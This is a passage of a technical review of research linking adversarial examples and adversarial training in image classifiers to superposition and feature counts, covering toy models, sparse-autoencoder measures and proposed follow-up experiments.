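In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one strong patch of strength 2 and 15 weak ones of strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the strong patch and 15 for the weak ones, so the network's weight on the weak pattern grows faster than its weight on the strong one. The gap widens because each weight's growth also depends on the square of its current value. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss gradient fades, so the weight on the strong pattern stays small. The network is accurate on clean images, but an attacker can fool it by replacing the weak patterns with those of another class.

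Adversarial training starts the same way, because the one-step attack has little effect while the weights are small. As B grows, the attack becomes strong enough to erase the weak patches, and B stops growing. A keeps growing, because a budget of 1.2 leaves 0.8 of a pattern with strength 2. In the simulation, clean accuracy was already perfect when robust accuracy began to rise from zero at about epoch 150.

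This theory doesn't predict that adversarial training makes a network learn fewer features. Standard training mainly learns the weak pattern of each class, while adversarial training partly learns the weak pattern and then adds the strong one. The theory also can't show how features compete for space, because it gives every feature its own direction at right angles to the others. Li and Li leave multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

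Their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN used images rebuilt with Ilyas and colleagues' method. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images rebuilt from a robust network and kept it low on those rebuilt from a standard network. This supports the theory only weakly, because the method defines a robust feature as whatever an adversarially trained network responds to.

### Superposition

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input, so there are infinitely many. To count features, researchers look inside the network and usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer. The layer's activations are then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.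 This works when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input, because features with overlapping directions then rarely interfere with one another.

The standard model of this comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). One version has 100 input features x, which the network compresses into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of feature 1 is

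‖W₁‖² x₁ + (W₁ · W₂) x₂ + (W₁ · W₃) x₃ + … + b₁.

If all the directions are at right angles, only the first term and the constant b₁ remain. If they overlap, each of the other features adds a small term that interferes with feature 1. On ordinary inputs, most of these interference terms are zero, the rest partly cancel, and a negative b₁ can suppress what is left.

An attacker can make all the terms have the same sign, as FGSM does with pixels. Suppose the network stores all 100 features as directions of length one, spread evenly through the 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps between feature 1 and the other 99 add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2 in size. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.2, the attacker can change each of the other 99 inputs by about 0.02, choosing the sign that raises feature 1. Each change adds about 0.004, and together they add about 0.4, twice as much as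 using the whole budget on feature 1 itself.

*Toy Models of Superposition* measures superposition by the number of features per dimension,

‖W‖_F² / (number of hidden units).

A fully stored feature adds about 1 to the squared Frobenius norm and a dropped feature adds nothing, so dividing the norm squared by the number of dimensions gives the features per dimension, which is 100/20 = 5 in the evenly spread example. As features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. A brief trial of adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it completely required training on attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

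*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found the same mechanism in classifiers attacked with PGD. In a synthetic task, a linear network had to pass the evidence for many classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. The overlaps between class directions predict the best attack, and PGD's perturbations matched that prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

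Stevinson and colleagues also put narrow layers into vision transformers. An attack that changed such a network's prediction from truck to car also shifted the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer had two dimensions (correlation 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Ten class scores can hardly move independently in two dimensions, so the high correlation is expected and doesn't measure how vulnerable the network is. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary. They didn't study adversarial training.

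### Adversarial training in the toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained the 100-feature model at 30 levels of sparsity, with and without adversarial training. They attacked inputs with a single gradient step whose ℓ2 length was 10% of the input's, and half of the adversarial training loss came from unaltered inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In the models they compared in detail, it also cut the average overlap between different features by about half.

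Part of this could come from the stored directions getting shorter. Features per dimension depends on their lengths, so 100 features with a squared length of 0.5 score the same as 50 with a squared length of 1. Shorter directions also have smaller overlaps. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully determine robustness. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features also matters. For example, vulnerability dipped at the sparsity where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

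Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, counted lost features more directly, treating a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. General shrinkage is unlikely to make a direction that short. With 100 equally strong features, adversarial training dropped more of them than standard training at all four sparsity levels tested, which Elimadi chose because the effect appears there. When features are much less sparse, both kinds of training drop most of them, and when features are extremely sparse, both keep all of them.

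Elimadi then built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, the standard model kept all 100.

The experiment's design strongly favours this result. The attack could again change each input by up to 10% of the average input length, which the strong features almost entirely determine. Based on the data-generating code, that limit is between about 0.9 and 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The limit is about twice the combined length of the active weak features in a typical input, so an attack could erase them all at once. The loss also puts little pressure on the model to keep them, because it is a squared error and losing a weak feature raises it 900 times less than losing a strong one. A dataset with feature strengths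 spread evenly between 0.2 and 6.0 would show where the cut-off lies and whether it changes with the attack limit.

Elimadi also reports that dropped features overlap more with other features than retained ones do. This is hard to interpret because the calculation first scales every direction to length one, and the direction of a feature that has almost vanished may be mostly noise.

Neither toy study settles what PGD does to a classifier. Both use one-step attacks, and their models have to reconstruct every input feature, whereas a classifier needs only enough information to choose a class. The toy models can drop features from a fixed list of 100 but can't add any, while an image classifier can learn new patterns to replace the ones it loses.

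### Robust ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in an image classifier, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks released by Salman and colleagues, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. (The layer widths given, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50, so the architecture is not entirely certain.)

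The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately with the same number of directions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that stores more features, with more overlap, should be harder to describe with a few directions. They say they can't think of any other change that would lower the reconstruction error.

A lower autoencoder reconstruction error need not mean that a network stores fewer features per dimension. Suppose a layer's activations all lie in an eight-dimensional subspace that stores 50 overlapping features. An autoencoder that may use eight directions at a time can learn the eight axes of that subspace and their opposites, and so reconstruct every activation with zero error despite heavy superposition. Adversarial training could therefore lower the error by making the activations vary along fewer dimensions, whatever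 happens to the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis ruled out a simpler explanation, a change in the overall size of the activations, by standardising them first. They acknowledge that their measures for real networks are only proxies.

### Counting features with PGD

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used PGD to train image classifiers and found that the number of features can increase or decrease. It also starts from a sparse autoencoder, but its feature count, F, depends on how evenly the network uses the dictionary. F has the same formula as the entropy effective rank, except that pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many images. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives a measure of superposition. In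 toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues varied the number of classes and the network size on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With two classes, PGD training increased the number of features, up to twofold. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, with the largest drops in early layers. With three classes, the number often rose at small perturbation budgets and fell at larger ones. Results on Fashion-MNIST, the harder dataset, leaned more towards a decrease.

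Adversarial training was more likely to increase the number of features in wider networks. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 to 32 units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it withstand attacks, while one without it has to lose some.

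In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the effect depended on depth. The feature count fell by up to half in the earliest layers, stayed about the same in the middle and rose to as much as four times its original value in the last layers. In a network a quarter as wide, the count fell less in the early layers and did not rise in the last ones.

### What budget did these networks face?

Bereska and colleagues give the training budgets as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but don't name the norm. It is probably ℓ∞, because their 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST match Mądry and colleagues' recipe for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

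On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would be nearly ten times the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). It would let an attacker change every colour value by up to 76 brightness levels. Yang and colleagues found images of different classes only 0.21 apart, so an attacker with this budget could turn some images into real images of another class. Under the ℓ2 norm, 0.3 would be less than the usual budget of 0.5.

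Other details suggest that the CIFAR-10 budgets were smaller than 0.1. The attack took ten steps of 2/255, which can change a colour value by at most 0.078. The reported growth rates also don't fit a budget of 0.3. Bereska and colleagues measure how much the feature count grows per unit of budget, relative to the count after standard training. This rate is about 43 higher for the full-width ResNet-18 than for the quarter-width one, whose count hardly changed, by their fitted trend. A rate of 43 would multiply the count by about 14 at a budget of 0.3, far more than the fourfold rise they describe in the last layers. At 8/255, it would multiply the count by about 2.3, which is plausible for an average over the layers.

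The paper also doesn't report clean or robust accuracy for the adversarially trained networks. This matters most for the narrow ones. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks predicted the same class for every image, and a network that did this would probably have a low feature count only because it had failed to learn the task.

### Why the results differ

The same change can lower one of the two measures for real networks and raise the other. Suppose each image activates only one of 100 directions in one layer, and all 100 are equally common. In another layer, every image activates the same ten directions by varying amounts. An autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time reconstructs the first layer perfectly and the second poorly, which by Gorton and Lewis's reasoning means the first has less superposition. But the entropy count is 100 for the first layer and about 10 for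 the second. If PGD training made each image activate fewer features while different images came to rely on different ones, the reconstruction error would fall and the entropy count would rise.

The task and the network's width also matter, because Bereska and colleagues found both rises and falls with the same measure. Their pattern would predict a fall on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so Gorton and Lewis's result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. The clearest disagreement is about the last layers of ResNet-18, where one group found a large rise in features and the other inferred less superposition. The difference in measures could be enough to explain this, but the studies also used different datasets and budgets, and nobody yet knows which difference is responsible.

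Applying both measures to the same networks would help settle this. Researchers could train one architecture on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with standard training and with PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and report clean and robust accuracy for each network. They would use the same autoencoder settings throughout and standardise the activations, since a fixed sparsity penalty affects small activations more than large ones. They would also record how many dimensions the activations occupy, so that a lower reconstruction error isn't mistaken for less superposition.

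A change in the number of features wouldn't show which features had changed. To find out, Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder jointly on a standard network and an adversarially trained one, so that both share a dictionary of feature directions. If PGD training mainly removes features, many directions should be active only in the standard network and few only in the robust one. If it replaces fragile features with robust ones, both groups should be large.
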